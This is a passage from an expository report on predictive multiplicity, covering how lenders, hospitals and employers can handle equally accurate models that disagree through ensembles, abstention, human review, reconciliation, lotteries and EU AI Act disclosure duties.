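The lender can run all ten models on every application and follow the majority, which would approve this applicant. Training and running ten models takes about ten times as much computation as one. That hardly matters for small models on tabular data, where Cooper and colleagues could train ensembles of about 5,000 models in under an hour. For a large language model, the extra computation may rule this option out.

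Averaging the models' probabilities can give a different result from voting. Suppose seven models put the applicant's chance of repaying at 0.55 and three put it at 0.05. With a cut-off of 0.5, a vote approves her, but averaging gives 0.40 and refuses her. Averaging takes into account how far each probability is from the cut-off, which helps if the probabilities are calibrated. Voting gives less influence to a faulty model with extreme outputs.

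One objection is that an ensemble depends on seeds too, since ten other seeds might have produced a different majority. That is true, but the dependence shrinks as the ensemble grows. With *m* models, the variance of the approving share is *q*(1 − *q*)/*m*, where *q* is the true share, so four times as many models halve the typical error. The chance that two separately trained ensembles give her opposite majority verdicts falls as follows:

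| Models in each ensemble | 70% of runs approve | 55% of runs approve | 50% of runs approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 50% | 50% |
| 11 | 14% | 46% | 50% |
| 51 | 0.3% | 36% | 50% |
| 101 | under 0.01% | 26% | 50% |

An ensemble of 51 models would settle her case if the true share of runs that reach the same verdict is 0.7. Voting does little to settle a case when the runs are almost evenly divided. Cooper and colleagues describe an example in which 101 models split 51 to 50, and training two more might reverse the result.

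The selective ensembles of Black, Leino and Fredrikson abstain only when a statistical test can't identify the majority verdict. This is not enough, because with 10,000 models a split of 52 to 48 per cent would easily pass such a test, although almost half the models would contradict the verdict.

### Withholding the verdict

Cooper and colleagues instead set a minimum level of agreement. Their procedure has four steps:

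1. Train a set of models, typically 101, each on its own bootstrapped sample of the records.
2. Run all the models on the new case and calculate its self-consistency, the chance that two of them agree.
3. If self-consistency is at least a chosen minimum *κ*, output the majority verdict.
4. Otherwise abstain, and leave the case to a person or another process.

Their examples use a minimum of 0.75, which requires at least 87 of 101 models to give the same verdict. With the lender's ten models, a nine-to-one split would meet the minimum but an eight-to-two split would not, so the applicant's file would go to a person.

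They also tested a double ensemble, in which each of the 101 voters is itself a majority vote of 51 models. These voters are steadier, so the double ensemble abstains less often but makes more mistakes. The datasets covered reoffending, income, employment, health insurance and credit, and the largest had 576,978 mortgage applications. Random forests gave these results on two of them, in per cent:

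| Dataset and group | Error of a single forest | Cases withheld | Error on the rest | Cases withheld by double ensemble | Error on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending (COMPAS), non-white | 36.9 | 53.9 | 23.3 | 10.6 | 32.3 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS), white | 35.9 | 53.6 | 23.9 | 10.8 | 30.2 |
| Income, women | 9.0 | 11.2 | 4.2 | 2.0 | 6.6 |
| Income, men | 21.2 | 28.4 | 10.7 | 5.4 | 17.3 |

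Error falls largely because the ensemble sets aside the hardest cases. On the income data, the error rate among the withheld cases was close to 40 per cent. Whether the whole system improves depends on who decides those cases and how well. For non-white people in the reoffending data, the ensemble and human reviewers together would beat a single forest if the reviewers were wrong less than about 49 per cent of the time. That standard is low, but they would have to review more than half of all cases.

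Cooper and colleagues report that differences in error rates between groups were small in almost every task once they looked at many models instead of a few. They argue that much of the unfairness in earlier research came from variation between individual models. But the false-positive and false-negative rates in their tables add up to each group's total error, so they are shares of everyone in the group, whereas a false-positive rate is normally a share of only the people who did not reoffend.

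By the usual definition of a false positive rate, single forests wrongly flagged about 35 per cent of non-white people and 26 per cent of white people who did not reoffend, a gap of 9 points compared with 2 in the published table. Abstention cut these rates to about 20 and 10 per cent but did not narrow the gap. It can also create a new difference between groups. In the income data, the ensemble withheld verdicts on men two and a half times as often as on women.

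Lockfisch and colleagues used a stricter rule, under which ensembles of two, five or ten networks gave a diagnosis only if all members agreed. This generally made verdicts more accurate and more stable. With one design, two single networks agreed on 95.9 per cent of abdominal scans. Two ensembles of ten agreed on 97.5 per cent of the scans on which a verdict was possible, even though the second ensemble's abstentions did not count as agreement. On breast ultrasound, this measure of agreement fell slightly for two of the four designs. On X-rays, the networks made many of the same mistakes, which a unanimity rule cannot detect.

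A rule that requires all models to agree gets stricter as the ensemble grows, because each added model is one more that could disagree. A lender that wants to change the size of its ensemble later should therefore require a minimum share of votes instead.

Abstention also deals with the objection about seeds better than a larger vote does. Suppose the lender requires at least nine votes out of ten for a verdict. If all possible runs were evenly divided on an applicant, she would get a verdict only about 2 per cent of the time, and two separately trained ensembles would give her opposite verdicts about once in 4,300 comparisons. Seeds could still determine whether she gets a quick answer or a review, but that matters much less to her than whether she gets the loan.

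### When one warning justifies a review

A majority vote can be the wrong rule when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. Suppose a hospital runs five models on a scan and one flags a possible tumour. The share of models that flag a tumour is calibrated, so one in five such patients has one. A missed tumour counts as a loss of 100 units, and a specialist's review, which always finds the tumour, counts as a loss of 5. Following the majority would then lose an average of 20 units per patient, compared with 5 for sending every such patient to a specialist.

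Without a review, the expected loss is 0.20 × 100 = 20, and with one it is 5. A review lowers the expected loss whenever the probability of a tumour is above 5/100 = 0.05. A majority vote would clear this patient even though the probability of a tumour is four times that threshold.

Suppose 100 of every 1,000 patients get a single warning and the rest get none. If 20 of the 100 have tumours, following the majority would miss them at a cost of 2,000, while reviewing all 100 patients would cost 500. If 9 of the other 900 have tumours, missing them would cost 900, while reviewing all 900 patients would cost 4,500. The hospital should therefore review the patients with one warning but not those with none.

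Reviewers miss things too. If a review costs *r*, a missed danger costs *c* and reviewers catch a share *s* of real dangers, referral pays when the probability is above

*r*/(*sc*).

With reviewers who catch only half the tumours, the threshold doubles to 0.10, and a single warning in five still justifies a review.

The calculation depends heavily on calibration. If only 3 per cent of patients with a single warning turned out to have a tumour, the expected loss would be 3 from ignoring the warning and 5 from a review. The hospital should therefore check what happened to past patients with the same split, and to those on whom the models agreed. On the Taiwanese credit data, more than one unanimous verdict in ten was wrong. If unanimous all-clears on scans were that unreliable, the rule would send every patient to a specialist.

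The hospital also should not keep adding models and refer a patient whenever any one of them gives a warning. If each model has an independent 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, ten models will flag about 10 per cent of healthy patients and a hundred will flag 63 per cent.

### A dissent that someone can check

The number of votes matters less when a dissenting verdict comes with a reason that somebody can check. Suppose nine versions of the lender's language model approve an application, and the tenth rejects it because two payslips for the same month list different employers. The seed may explain why only that version's output mentioned the payslips, but it doesn't affect what is printed on them, which a clerk can check.

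If the payslips do name different employers, the lender has learned something about the application that the other nine answers may not reflect. The clerk still has to ask whether this justifies a refusal, since the applicant may have two jobs. If the payslips name the same employer, the stated reason for the refusal is false. The clerk's check meets Vavova's requirement of independence because it does not rely on any of the ten versions.

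A model's written reasons may not have produced its verdict, but the clerk doesn't need to know whether they did. The lender wants to know whether the application is sound, and a true and relevant point about the payslips helps answer that, however the model arrived at it. An ordinary credit network outputs only a score and gives the clerk no reasons to check, so its disagreement counts only as one vote.

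### Whether reviewers follow the score they see

Referring a case to a person does not remove the influence of an arbitrary score if the reviewer simply follows it. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, tested whether admissions officers follow such scores at a selective US university during the 2022 admissions cycle. The officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each of 19,545 applications. The researchers randomly chose which of two similarly accurate models supplied each score, and the officers did not know which.

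One model was trained on the previous year's applications and the other on the previous two years', so part of their disagreement may reflect real changes between years. The models gave different scores to 73.2 per cent of applicants, and the average difference across all applicants was 1.49 points.

Among the 14,305 applicants with conflicting scores, showing the higher one raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points (standard error 0.33). The effect was not statistically distinguishable from zero and did not grow steadily with the size of the disagreement. Lee and colleagues conclude that the choice of model had little influence on decisions.

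The experiment rules out a large effect, but not one big enough to matter to applicants. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 1.1 percentage points. Only about 4 per cent of these applicants got in when officers saw the lower score, so an increase of 1.1 points would improve their chances by more than a quarter.

The result may also depend on how the university used the score. It was a rough guide to which files deserved attention, with no cut-off, and experienced officers also read essays and recommendation letters. The experiment doesn't show whether they gave the score little weight or relied on it but ignored small differences. A loan officer who has two minutes per file and sees "refuse" on a screen might behave quite differently.

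People who decide independently of the score can still judge badly. The study did not measure whether the admissions decisions were correct, and Lee and colleagues warn against treating it as an endorsement of human oversight in general. They cite mixed evidence from other studies. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that child-welfare workers were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong, whereas Sele and Chugunova found that human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations.

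The lender could reduce the risk by having the loan officer read the file and record a provisional view before seeing any model's verdict. The officer could then see how all the models' verdicts split and any reasons that can be checked, which are more informative than one model's answer. The lender could also have two officers judge a sample of files separately, because a person's verdict may depend on arbitrary factors too.

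### Asking for more information

A review helps most when the reviewer can get information that the models did not have. If the applicant's file lacks her recent bank statements, the lender can ask for them, though this means some delay and effort for both sides. Rerunning the same ten models on the same file would provide no new information.

Suppose the lender earns 10 on a loan that is repaid and loses 40 on a default. At a 70 per cent chance of repayment, the expected result is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −5, so the lender should refuse. But that 70 per cent could be the average of two groups. Suppose 60 per cent of these applicants have reassuring bank statements and repay 90 per cent of the time, while the other 40 per cent repay only 40 per cent of the time.

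With the statements, the lender can approve the first group at an expected profit of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5 each and refuse the second. The average profit is then 0.6 × 5 = 3 per applicant asked. If collecting and reading each applicant's statements costs less than 3, the lender should ask for them, because both it and most of the applicants it would otherwise have refused will gain.

By the same calculation, the lender gains nothing by asking for the statements if nothing in them could change its decision, however evenly the models are split.

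### Correcting models that disagree

Disagreement can also show the lender where its models are wrong. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, describe a procedure called Reconcile for two models that output probabilities. The user chooses how large a difference counts as disagreement (*ε*) and what share of cases with such a difference is tolerable (*α*). The procedure also needs fresh cases with known outcomes, which neither model saw in training. It then works as follows:

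1. Find the cases on which the two probabilities differ by more than *ε*. Stop if they make up less than a share *α* of the total.
2. Divide these cases into two groups, according to which model gives the higher probability.
3. In each group, compare each model's average prediction with the share of cases in which the event happened.
4. For each model in each group, square the gap between prediction and outcome and multiply it by the group's share of all cases. Choose the model and group with the largest result.
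5. Shift that model's predictions for everyone in that group by the size of the gap, so that their average is right.
6. Return to step 1 with the corrected model.

Suppose the lender uses 4,000 fresh loans, with *ε* at 0.2 and *α* at 0.05. On 400 of the loans, model A's predicted probability of repayment is more than 0.2 above model B's, and on no loan is B's more than 0.2 above A's. For these 400 loans, A predicts an average repayment rate of 80 per cent and B predicts 50 per cent, but 60 per cent of the borrowers repaid. A's average is 20 points too high and B's is 10 points too low, so the procedure subtracts 0.20 from A's prediction for each of the 400 borrowers. The lender then checks again for differences larger than 0.2.

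In such a group, the two models' average predictions differ by more than *ε*. The group's repayment rate can't match both, so at least one model is off by at least *ε*/2. Correcting that model also improves its Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for repayment, 0 for default). If the group makes up a share *μ* of all cases and the model's average prediction is off by *Δ*, the score falls by *μΔ*². Here the improvement is 0.10 × 0.20² = 0.004.

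Each round lowers one model's score, where lower is better, by at least a fixed amount, and the score can't fall below zero, so the procedure must end. Roth and colleagues conclude that if two equally accurate models disagree substantially on many people, at least one of them can be improved. Developers keep finding equally accurate models that disagree because they usually stay within one family of models, such as neural networks of a given design, and a corrected model may not belong to that family.

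Agreement does not make the predictions true. Roth and colleagues compare a world in which every day has a 50 per cent chance of rain with one in which somebody tossed a coin for each day in advance to decide whether it would rain. Nobody could tell the two worlds apart from records of past rain, and reconciled models could agree on 0.5 for every day in either. Similarly, two credit models may agree on a 0.7 probability of repayment for an applicant who is in fact certain to repay.

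The procedure seems to work quickly in practice. In *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025), Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues ran it 4,517 times on pairs of models for crime, income, credit and census data. It always finished within seven rounds, and in nearly all cases no large differences between the models remained on the test data. The models' Brier scores generally improved.

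To combine more than two models, they reconciled a pair, kept one of the results, reconciled it with the next model, and continued through the set. The final model's Brier score was better than a majority vote's by 0.032 on average. Part of that advantage may arise because a vote outputs only yes or no, and the Brier score penalizes a wrong yes or no heavily. Reconcile also used a fifth of the data for its corrections. On the one task where the models predicted a continuous quantity, a simple average did better than Reconcile.

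The order in which the lender reconciled its models would be a new arbitrary factor. On the income data, Behzad and colleagues got a final score of 0.155 with one order and 0.146 with another. The lender would need to set the order in advance and check whether the applicant's verdict changes with a different order.

Behzad and colleagues also prove that when a model is accurate for a minority group, a model reconciled with it gains some of that accuracy. But the guarantee covers only groups that make up at least √(4*ε* + 3*α*) of the population. With their settings of *ε* = 0.2 and *α* = 0.05, that is 97 per cent, so the guarantee covers no minority. The lender would have to test accuracy for each group directly.

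The main drawback is the need for fresh data. The number of cases needed for the theoretical guarantee grows in proportion to 1/(*α*³*ε*²), which is 200,000 at these settings before constants and logarithmic factors. The experiments suggest that far fewer can be enough, but a lender with 2,000 spare loans could not rely on the guarantee. It would also know outcomes only for the loans it had approved.

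Reconcile also leaves two nearly equal predictions unchanged even when they fall on opposite sides of the lender's cut-off. Du, Ngo and Wu (2024), in *Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making*, extend the procedure to look for cases where the two models recommend different actions. They aim to reduce these conflicts without making either model's decisions worse on average.

The models will still disagree about some applicants after all this. Roth and colleagues argue that if these are only 1 per cent of applicants, the lender can afford to send them to a panel of experts. It could instead use the more favourable prediction. That suits decisions where the person has a clear preference and a mistake does little harm. With the hospital's scans, though, choosing the more favourable verdict would mean ignoring the warning.

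### When an update overturns earlier verdicts

A year later, the lender retrains its model on newer loans, and some of its verdicts change. Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models*, study predictive churn, the share of cases on which the old and new models disagree. If accuracy rises from 90 to 91 per cent, churn could be anywhere from 1 to 19 per cent.

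For yes-or-no verdicts with known outcomes, the lender can work out how many changes were improvements. The share of verdicts corrected minus the share newly wrong equals the gain in accuracy, and their sum equals the churn. If churn is 5 per cent and accuracy rises by 1 percentage point, the update corrected 3 per cent of verdicts and changed another 2 per cent from right to wrong.

Many of the verdicts that change after a small update are predictable. Watson-Daniels and colleagues trained networks on income, credit and mortgage data. Adding the last 5 per cent of the training data changed between 0.7 and 2.9 per cent of verdicts. Between 73 and 85 per cent of those changes were in cases on which comparable versions of the old model had already disagreed. When the update doubled the training data, that share fell to between 47 and 68 per cent. A list of such cases is therefore a useful warning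 before a small update, but it misses many of the people whose verdicts a large update changes.

Retraining with a different seed does not help, because one random training run has the same expected churn as another from the same procedure, as Watson-Daniels and colleagues prove. Equally good versions of networks designed to estimate their own uncertainty conflicted on 10 to 14 per cent of cases, compared with 2 to 5 per cent for standard networks, although the uncertainty estimates did help to identify the unstable cases. *Exploring Predictive Arbitrariness as Unfairness via Predictive Multiplicity and Predictive Churn* also reports that such methods do not immediately reduce either these conflicts or churn.

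Developers can reduce churn by training the new model partly to imitate the old one, or by penalising departures from it. Either method may also preserve the old model's mistakes, so the lender should check how many of them the new model would otherwise have corrected.

The lender can judge whether new evidence overturned a particular verdict by training ten runs of each version and comparing how many approve the applicant. If three of the ten old runs approved her and nine of the ten new ones do, chance alone would produce a difference that large only about 2 per cent of the time. A change from four to six could easily be chance, and in that case the lender should treat her case as contested under both versions and send her file for review.

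What to do about past verdicts depends on whether anyone can still act on them. If at least nine of the ten new runs approve someone the lender refused, it can invite that person to reapply. It has less reason to withdraw loans it has granted, because borrowers have made plans around them. The hospital's cost rule also applies to old scans. If recalling a patient and repeating the review costs 10 and a missed tumour still costs 100, the hospital should recall anyone it previously cleared whose calibrated risk under the new models is above 10 per cent, even if most of those models would clear the patient again.

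## Whether arbitrary variation should be removed or kept

Voting, abstention and review all reduce a seed's influence on verdicts. But if every lender removes the variation in the same way, they may all refuse the same applicant. Some philosophers and computer scientists therefore argue for keeping some variation, or even adding it on purpose.

### What the refused applicant can complain about

Suppose the lender keeps one model, which refuses the applicant, and she asks why. The lender can tell her which entries in her file lowered her score, but it can't say why it used this model when seven others, just as accurate, would have approved her. It also can't name a relevant difference between her and an approved applicant who was equally likely to repay. In *Model Multiplicity*, Black and colleagues call this a loss of justifiability. Lenders could once answer that they had chosen the most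 accurate model, but that answer fails when several models are equally accurate.

US credit law does not settle her complaint. Black and colleagues point out that lenders must give the main reasons for a refusal, and that Congress wanted to protect borrowers from arbitrary information. But unless someone alleges a discriminatory effect, the lender does not have to justify how it decides.

The complaint is weaker when a person makes the decision and gives the score little weight, as the admissions officers in Lee and colleagues' study may have done.

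### Creel and Hellman's argument

The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argued in 2022 that an isolated arbitrary decision by an employer or lender does not wrong the person it affects. They call a decision arbitrary when the selection method serves the employer's or lender's own aims badly. A lender that chooses borrowers badly loses money, but it has no duty to applicants to maximize its profit.

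They don't think the principle of treating like cases alike changes this. People are alike or different only with respect to some purpose, such as finding borrowers who will repay. If a lender treats two equally reliable borrowers differently, the complaint is again that its method serves that purpose badly, which they have already rejected. A lender does wrong if it breaks a promise to use certain criteria or refuses someone because of her race, but the wrong is the broken promise or the discrimination.

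Creel and Hellman argue that arbitrary decisions become a moral problem when one system makes them across a whole sector. An applicant whom one employer rejects for an arbitrary reason can apply to another, but if every employer uses the same system, the same reason excludes her everywhere. Exclusion from work or credit on that scale needs a justification, which an arbitrary rule cannot provide. Even a rule that serves employers well may not justify it. Creel and Hellman therefore want to make decisions less uniform, for example by randomly choosing among about equally good models for each decision.

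Black and colleagues reply that the credit laws seem to protect people from arbitrary decisions whether or not they can go to another lender. They add that governments have a special legal duty to decide consistently. Creel and Hellman's argument is about private bodies pursuing their own aims, so it is a much weaker defense of arbitrary decisions by a benefits office than by a lender.

The two sides can draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence. Black and colleagues cite a study of 500,000 credit files in which 29 per cent of consumers had scores that differed by at least 50 points between the three US credit bureaus. The legal scholars Citron and Pasquale took this as a sign of arbitrary scoring. But the variation also means that someone with a low score at one bureau may have a better chance with a lender that uses another.

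### Ten employers and one model

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Suppose ten employers each use their own model, and each model has a 0.3 chance of refusing a qualified applicant, independently of the others. The chance that all ten refuse her is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million, but it rises to 0.3 if they all use the same model.

But models trained on the same data do not make independent errors. Suppose every training run would refuse the same 20 per cent of qualified applicants, perhaps because foreign degrees are undervalued in the shared records. The seed decides the verdicts on the other 80 per cent, and each run refuses each of them with probability 0.125. A qualified applicant's average chance of refusal by one employer is still 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3. But the chance that all ten employers refuse is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125¹⁰, which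 is almost exactly 0.2.

Ten separately trained models can therefore shut out nearly as many people as one shared model. On the Taiwanese credit data, 24 networks were unanimous on more than nine cases in ten, so 24 lenders each using a different network would have been close to a monoculture.

Employers often share software vendors as well as data. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, cite a report that over 60 per cent of Fortune 100 companies use the same hiring-software vendor. Even if the vendor adapts its model to each company, the verdicts may be correlated. Some organisations also use federated learning, in which they train a model jointly without pooling their records. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026) cites earlier research in which federated learning made predictions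 much more uniform across the participants.

An auditor can measure the problem by counting the people whom every decision-maker refuses. Bommasani and colleagues formalised this idea in *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), but they warn that some of these refusals are justified. For example, every law firm should turn away a would-be lawyer who has not passed the bar exam.

### When the number of places is fixed

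The ten-employer calculation assumes that employers hire everyone their models accept. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) object that employers usually have a fixed number of jobs, so the same number of people are left without a job under either system. If all employers share a ranking and the first one hires the top candidate, the second will hire the runner-up.

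In one example, three candidates apply to two employers, each with one job. If both employers use the same random ranking, a given candidate comes last, and so gets no job, in two of the six possible orders. If they use separate random rankings, she gets no job in 12 of the 36 possible pairs of orders. Her chance of unemployment is one third in both cases.

Separate rankings don't guarantee that different people miss out each year, either. If one employer ranks the candidates A, B, C and the other ranks them C, B, A, then B gets no job. If both employers reverse their rankings the next year, B still gets no job.

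Hedden and Raghavan's objection is convincing for jobs and university places. They extend it to credit because lenders have a roughly fixed amount to lend, but it fits credit less well. A lender that approves everyone above a cut-off may well make more loans in a good year, so the ten-employer calculation is closer to the truth for its applicants.

Variation can also improve decisions overall. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that employers can end up with worse hires as a group by sharing an algorithm, even one more accurate than any employer's own. Two independent assessments contain more information than one, and employers lose that extra information when they all use the same algorithm.

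A shared system can keep the information in separate assessments by combining them. Hedden and Raghavan simulated hiring from 1,000 candidates whose true quality employers could only estimate. Employers with separate estimates hired better people than employers who shared one equally noisy estimate. Employers who shared the average of all the separate estimates did best.

Changing the seed provides little of this benefit, because models trained on the same records make many of the same errors. Diversity therefore adds information mainly when the data differ, as when one employer uses a work test and another uses references.

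Hedden and Raghavan think the strongest objection to monoculture is that it may stop people from learning about overlooked options. If the first few recruiters scroll past a good candidate, a shared platform may stop showing her to anyone. In their simulations, groups that learned separately identified the better of two options more often than one group with shared information. They add that most large platforms already deliberately test less certain options, which reduces the risk.

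### Lotteries for scarce goods

Jain, Creel and Wilson want to use chance openly when there are more deserving people than places. They start from the philosopher John Broome's theory of fairness, in which a person has a claim to a good when fairness requires that she get it. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, simply giving it to one ignores the other's claim. A lottery at least gives both a chance. Broome thinks people with slightly weaker claims should also have a chance, in proportion to the strength of their claims.

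Jain and colleagues add that models only estimate people's claims, so a decision-maker that always follows one model's ranking repeats the same mistakes about the same people. They suggest training several models on different samples of the data, giving places to the people whom every model selects, and holding a weighted lottery for the rest.

Suppose an agency has ten places on a training course. It runs ten models, and each lists the ten people most likely to stay unemployed without help. Six people are on every list and get places. Eight others are on only some of the lists: two are on seven, four are on five and two are on three. The agency fills the remaining four places by drawing from these eight names one at a time, with each person's chance proportional to the number of lists they are on. In the first draw, a person on seven lists has a chance of 7/40, or 17.5 per cent, and a person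 on three has a chance of 3/40, or 7.5 per cent.

If the agency had used one of the ten models at random, a person on seven lists would have had a 70 per cent chance of a place. Using a single unexamined seed is therefore a kind of lottery too. But with an open lottery, the agency can publish the odds and make a new draw for the next course, whereas a fixed model would keep rejecting the same people.

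Jain and colleagues tested their method on Swiss unemployment records, with places for a quarter of the people. They measured the share of those selected who stayed unemployed for at least a year. With random forests, the share was 64.3 per cent when places went to the people with the highest scores and 64.1 per cent with the lottery, which allocated about a third of the places. With single decision trees, whose verdicts varied more, the lottery allocated almost three-quarters of the places, and the share fell from 62.9 to 61.5 per cent.

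They also simulated several decision-makers, each of which gave half its places to the strongest claims and raffled the other half among the people next in line. With more than two decision-makers, the share of people who got nothing from any of them fell by over a fifth. Expected benefit fell by about 2 percentage points.

### Objections to lotteries

These losses are small because the lotteries left out the people with the strongest and weakest claims. Larger lotteries cause disproportionately larger losses and can be plainly unfair. The philosopher Brad Hooker imagines a weighted lottery for a medicine between one patient who will die without it and another who will only lose a finger. It would be very unfair if the second patient won. Jain and colleagues accept this point, so they restrict the lottery to people near the cut-off.

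Hedden and Raghavan question whether unequal claims call for a lottery. Broome finds it implausible that someone with a slightly weaker claim should get no chance of receiving the good. They say he gives no argument for this, and that fairness may require giving the good to whoever has the strongest claim. The case for a lottery seems stronger when the decision-maker can't tell whose claim is stronger, as when equally good models rank two people differently.

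A lottery also gives people with identical files different outcomes, though its defenders can reply that it treats them alike by giving them the same odds. That reply works for a scarce good but not for a criminal verdict. Jain and colleagues rule out lotteries in criminal justice because a court must judge each defendant on the facts of the case, not by comparison with other defendants.

Finally, chance can hide an official's responsibility for a mistake, because an applicant who was wrongly left out of a draw may think she was just unlucky. *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (2024) similarly describes how online platforms may remove far too many or too few posts without anyone noticing when nobody can tell correct removals from mistaken or arbitrary ones. An agency that holds a lottery should publish the entry rules and odds beforehand and keep a record of the draw. It should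 also tell unsuccessful applicants whether they lost the draw or were never entered in it.

### What affected people prefer

Members of the public seem to dislike both deciding by lottery and leaving the verdict to an unexamined random seed. Meyer, Kim and colleagues surveyed 358 US adults for *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2025). Each participant read about one of eight uses of AI, such as detecting tumours, choosing whom to audit for tax or awarding airline upgrades. They rated the system's fairness before and after learning that a second, equally good model gave some conflicting verdicts.

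On average, people's ratings hardly changed. They became slightly less confident that the outcomes would be good and fair, but slightly more willing to accept the use of AI for the task.

They had much clearer views about what to do when the models disagreed. Shown pairs of options, they chose a human expert 79.5 per cent of the times that option was offered and a random outcome only 27.9 per cent. Keeping the original model was also unpopular, though usually less so than randomising. They chose training a more complex model more than half the times it was offered. They preferred a human expert more strongly when the stakes were high.

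Meyer and colleagues note that, for someone who faces a decision only once, keeping the original model is mathematically much the same as choosing at random. They suggest that people may value the predictability and accountability of a fixed model, but they did not ask survey respondents for their reasons.

The survey is only weak evidence against the lotteries that Jain and colleagues propose. The description of the random option did not include odds based on the strength of people's claims, and most of the scenarios were not about sharing out a scarce good. Participants found randomising more acceptable for rewards than for punishments, and often suggested it themselves for airline upgrades. The scenarios were hypothetical, and no participant learned that the models disagreed about his or her own case. The popularity of human experts among participants doesn't show that experts would decide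 better.

### Replacing the seed with a reason

When several models are equally accurate, a developer can choose among them by a second criterion. Black and colleagues recommend writing down a rule for what counts as an acceptable model, with the reasons for each requirement. In their loan example, a model must be more than 95 per cent accurate, use only recent banking activity, and have nearly equal true positive rates across demographic groups. If a positive verdict means "will repay", the last requirement means the model must identify good borrowers about equally often in each group.

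A developer choosing among equally accurate models could consider fairness, and discrimination law may sometimes require this. The developer could also favor simplicity. Black and colleagues cite an interpretable model of credit risk that was as accurate as neural networks, and a lender could explain the model's verdicts much more easily. A lender could also prefer a model that relies on things applicants can change, such as their savings, so that those it refuses have a realistic way to qualify later.

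The rule should state the result that the developer wants, because removing a controversial input may not make the verdicts fairer. A model can often reach the same predictions from other inputs. A lender that chooses the fairest of its ten models should also confirm the result on fresh data, because measured fairness depends on the seed. It also depends on when in training the developer measures it, as the researcher Prakhar Ganesh mentions in AIhub's interview *Studying multiplicity* (2026). Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) are more doubtful, and argue that having many equally good models may not bring the hoped-for benefits, including less discrimination.

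With a second criterion, the lender can give the applicant a better answer, which is that it chose the simplest or the fairest of the accurate models. But this explains the choice of model and isn't evidence about whether she will repay. If seven of ten comparable models still predict that she will, the lender has as much reason as before to review her case. Several models may also meet the criterion and disagree about her, so the lender still needs a policy for those conflicts.

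### Which policy suits which decision

Gur-Arieh and Lee (2025) set out when to prefer consistency and when to prefer diversity. As Ganesh and colleagues summarise their view in *Data as a Lever*, consistency is better for factual questions or when there is only one decision-maker, even if the consistent rule rests on an arbitrary choice. Diversity is better for questions of value or when there are many decision-makers. Together with the arguments about scarce goods, this suggests the following policies:

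| Decision | Policy | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| One decision-maker and a factual question, such as whether a scan shows a tumour | Combine models and review contested cases | Seed variation only adds errors |
| One body applying a policy to everyone, such as a platform removing posts | Give like cases the same verdict and allow appeals | People have nowhere else to go |
| Many decision-makers and a question of judgement, such as who would make a good colleague | Avoid a single shared model | One questionable standard should not shut people out everywhere |
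| A scarce good and nearly equal claims | Hold a lottery among people near the cut-off | Nobody can show whose claim is stronger |
| A minor choice that recurs, such as which advert to show | Choose afresh each time, in proportion to the models' verdicts | Mistakes cost little, and the person sees a mixture |
| A judgement on someone's conduct, such as a criminal verdict | Never use a lottery | The person is entitled to a decision on the facts |

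Lending fits two of Gur-Arieh and Lee's categories, because repayment is a factual question but there are many lenders. Suppose 30 per cent of training runs would approve an applicant. If ten lenders each deploy one run with its own seed, the chance that at least one approves her is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97 per cent. If each lender instead trains 51 models on the same data and follows their majority verdict, that chance falls below 2 per cent. Lenders that each remove the effect of the seed can therefore create a monoculture without sharing a model.

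Whether that harms her depends on whether the share of runs is calibrated. If it is, she has only a 30 per cent chance of repaying, and variation between seeds would help her get a loan she would probably default on. If the shared records underestimate people like her, a lender with better information would serve her better than a lucky seed. Borrowers would probably be best served if each lender decided consistently but different lenders used different evidence.

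## What developers should disclose and auditors should request

A refused applicant cannot see how many models the lender trained or what results the others gave for her application. A regulator can find out only if the lender kept records, and the records a lender must keep depend on where it operates.

### The EU AI Act on accuracy for particular people

The EU's AI Act puts most of its duties for high-risk systems on the provider, which develops the system, and fewer on the deployer, which uses it. A lender that builds its own credit model is both. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the Act lists creditworthiness assessment as a high-risk use.

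Three articles of the EU AI Act are relevant to conflicting verdicts. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and the provider must declare that level and its metrics in the instructions for use, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. Article 11 requires technical documentation for the authorities. The Commission's *Annex IV* page lists its required contents, including degrees of accuracy for "specific persons or groups of persons". Article 13 also requires the provider to tell deployers how the system performs for such persons or groups, but only "when appropriate", according to the Commission's *Article 13* page.

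In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel and colleagues base their legal argument on these articles. The Act does not define accuracy, but the Commission's request to the standards bodies describes it as a system's capability to perform its task. The share of correct verdicts is only one way to measure that capability. Frohnapfel and colleagues read "specific persons" as individuals. Because a provider can't know in advance who will apply to a deployer, they suggest that the provider supply a tool that runs each new case through a set of comparable models and reports the conflict ratio. For the lender's applicant, that ratio would be 0.3.

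Much of this goes further than the text:

| Subject | What the articles require | What Frohnapfel and colleagues recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Declare levels and metrics | Also measure how far comparable models conflict |
| Particular people | Document accuracy for specific persons or groups | Let deployers check the conflict ratio of every person |
| Other models | No stated duty to train any | Search deliberately for comparable ones |
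| Contested cases | Provide for human oversight in general | Do not rely on the automated verdict alone |

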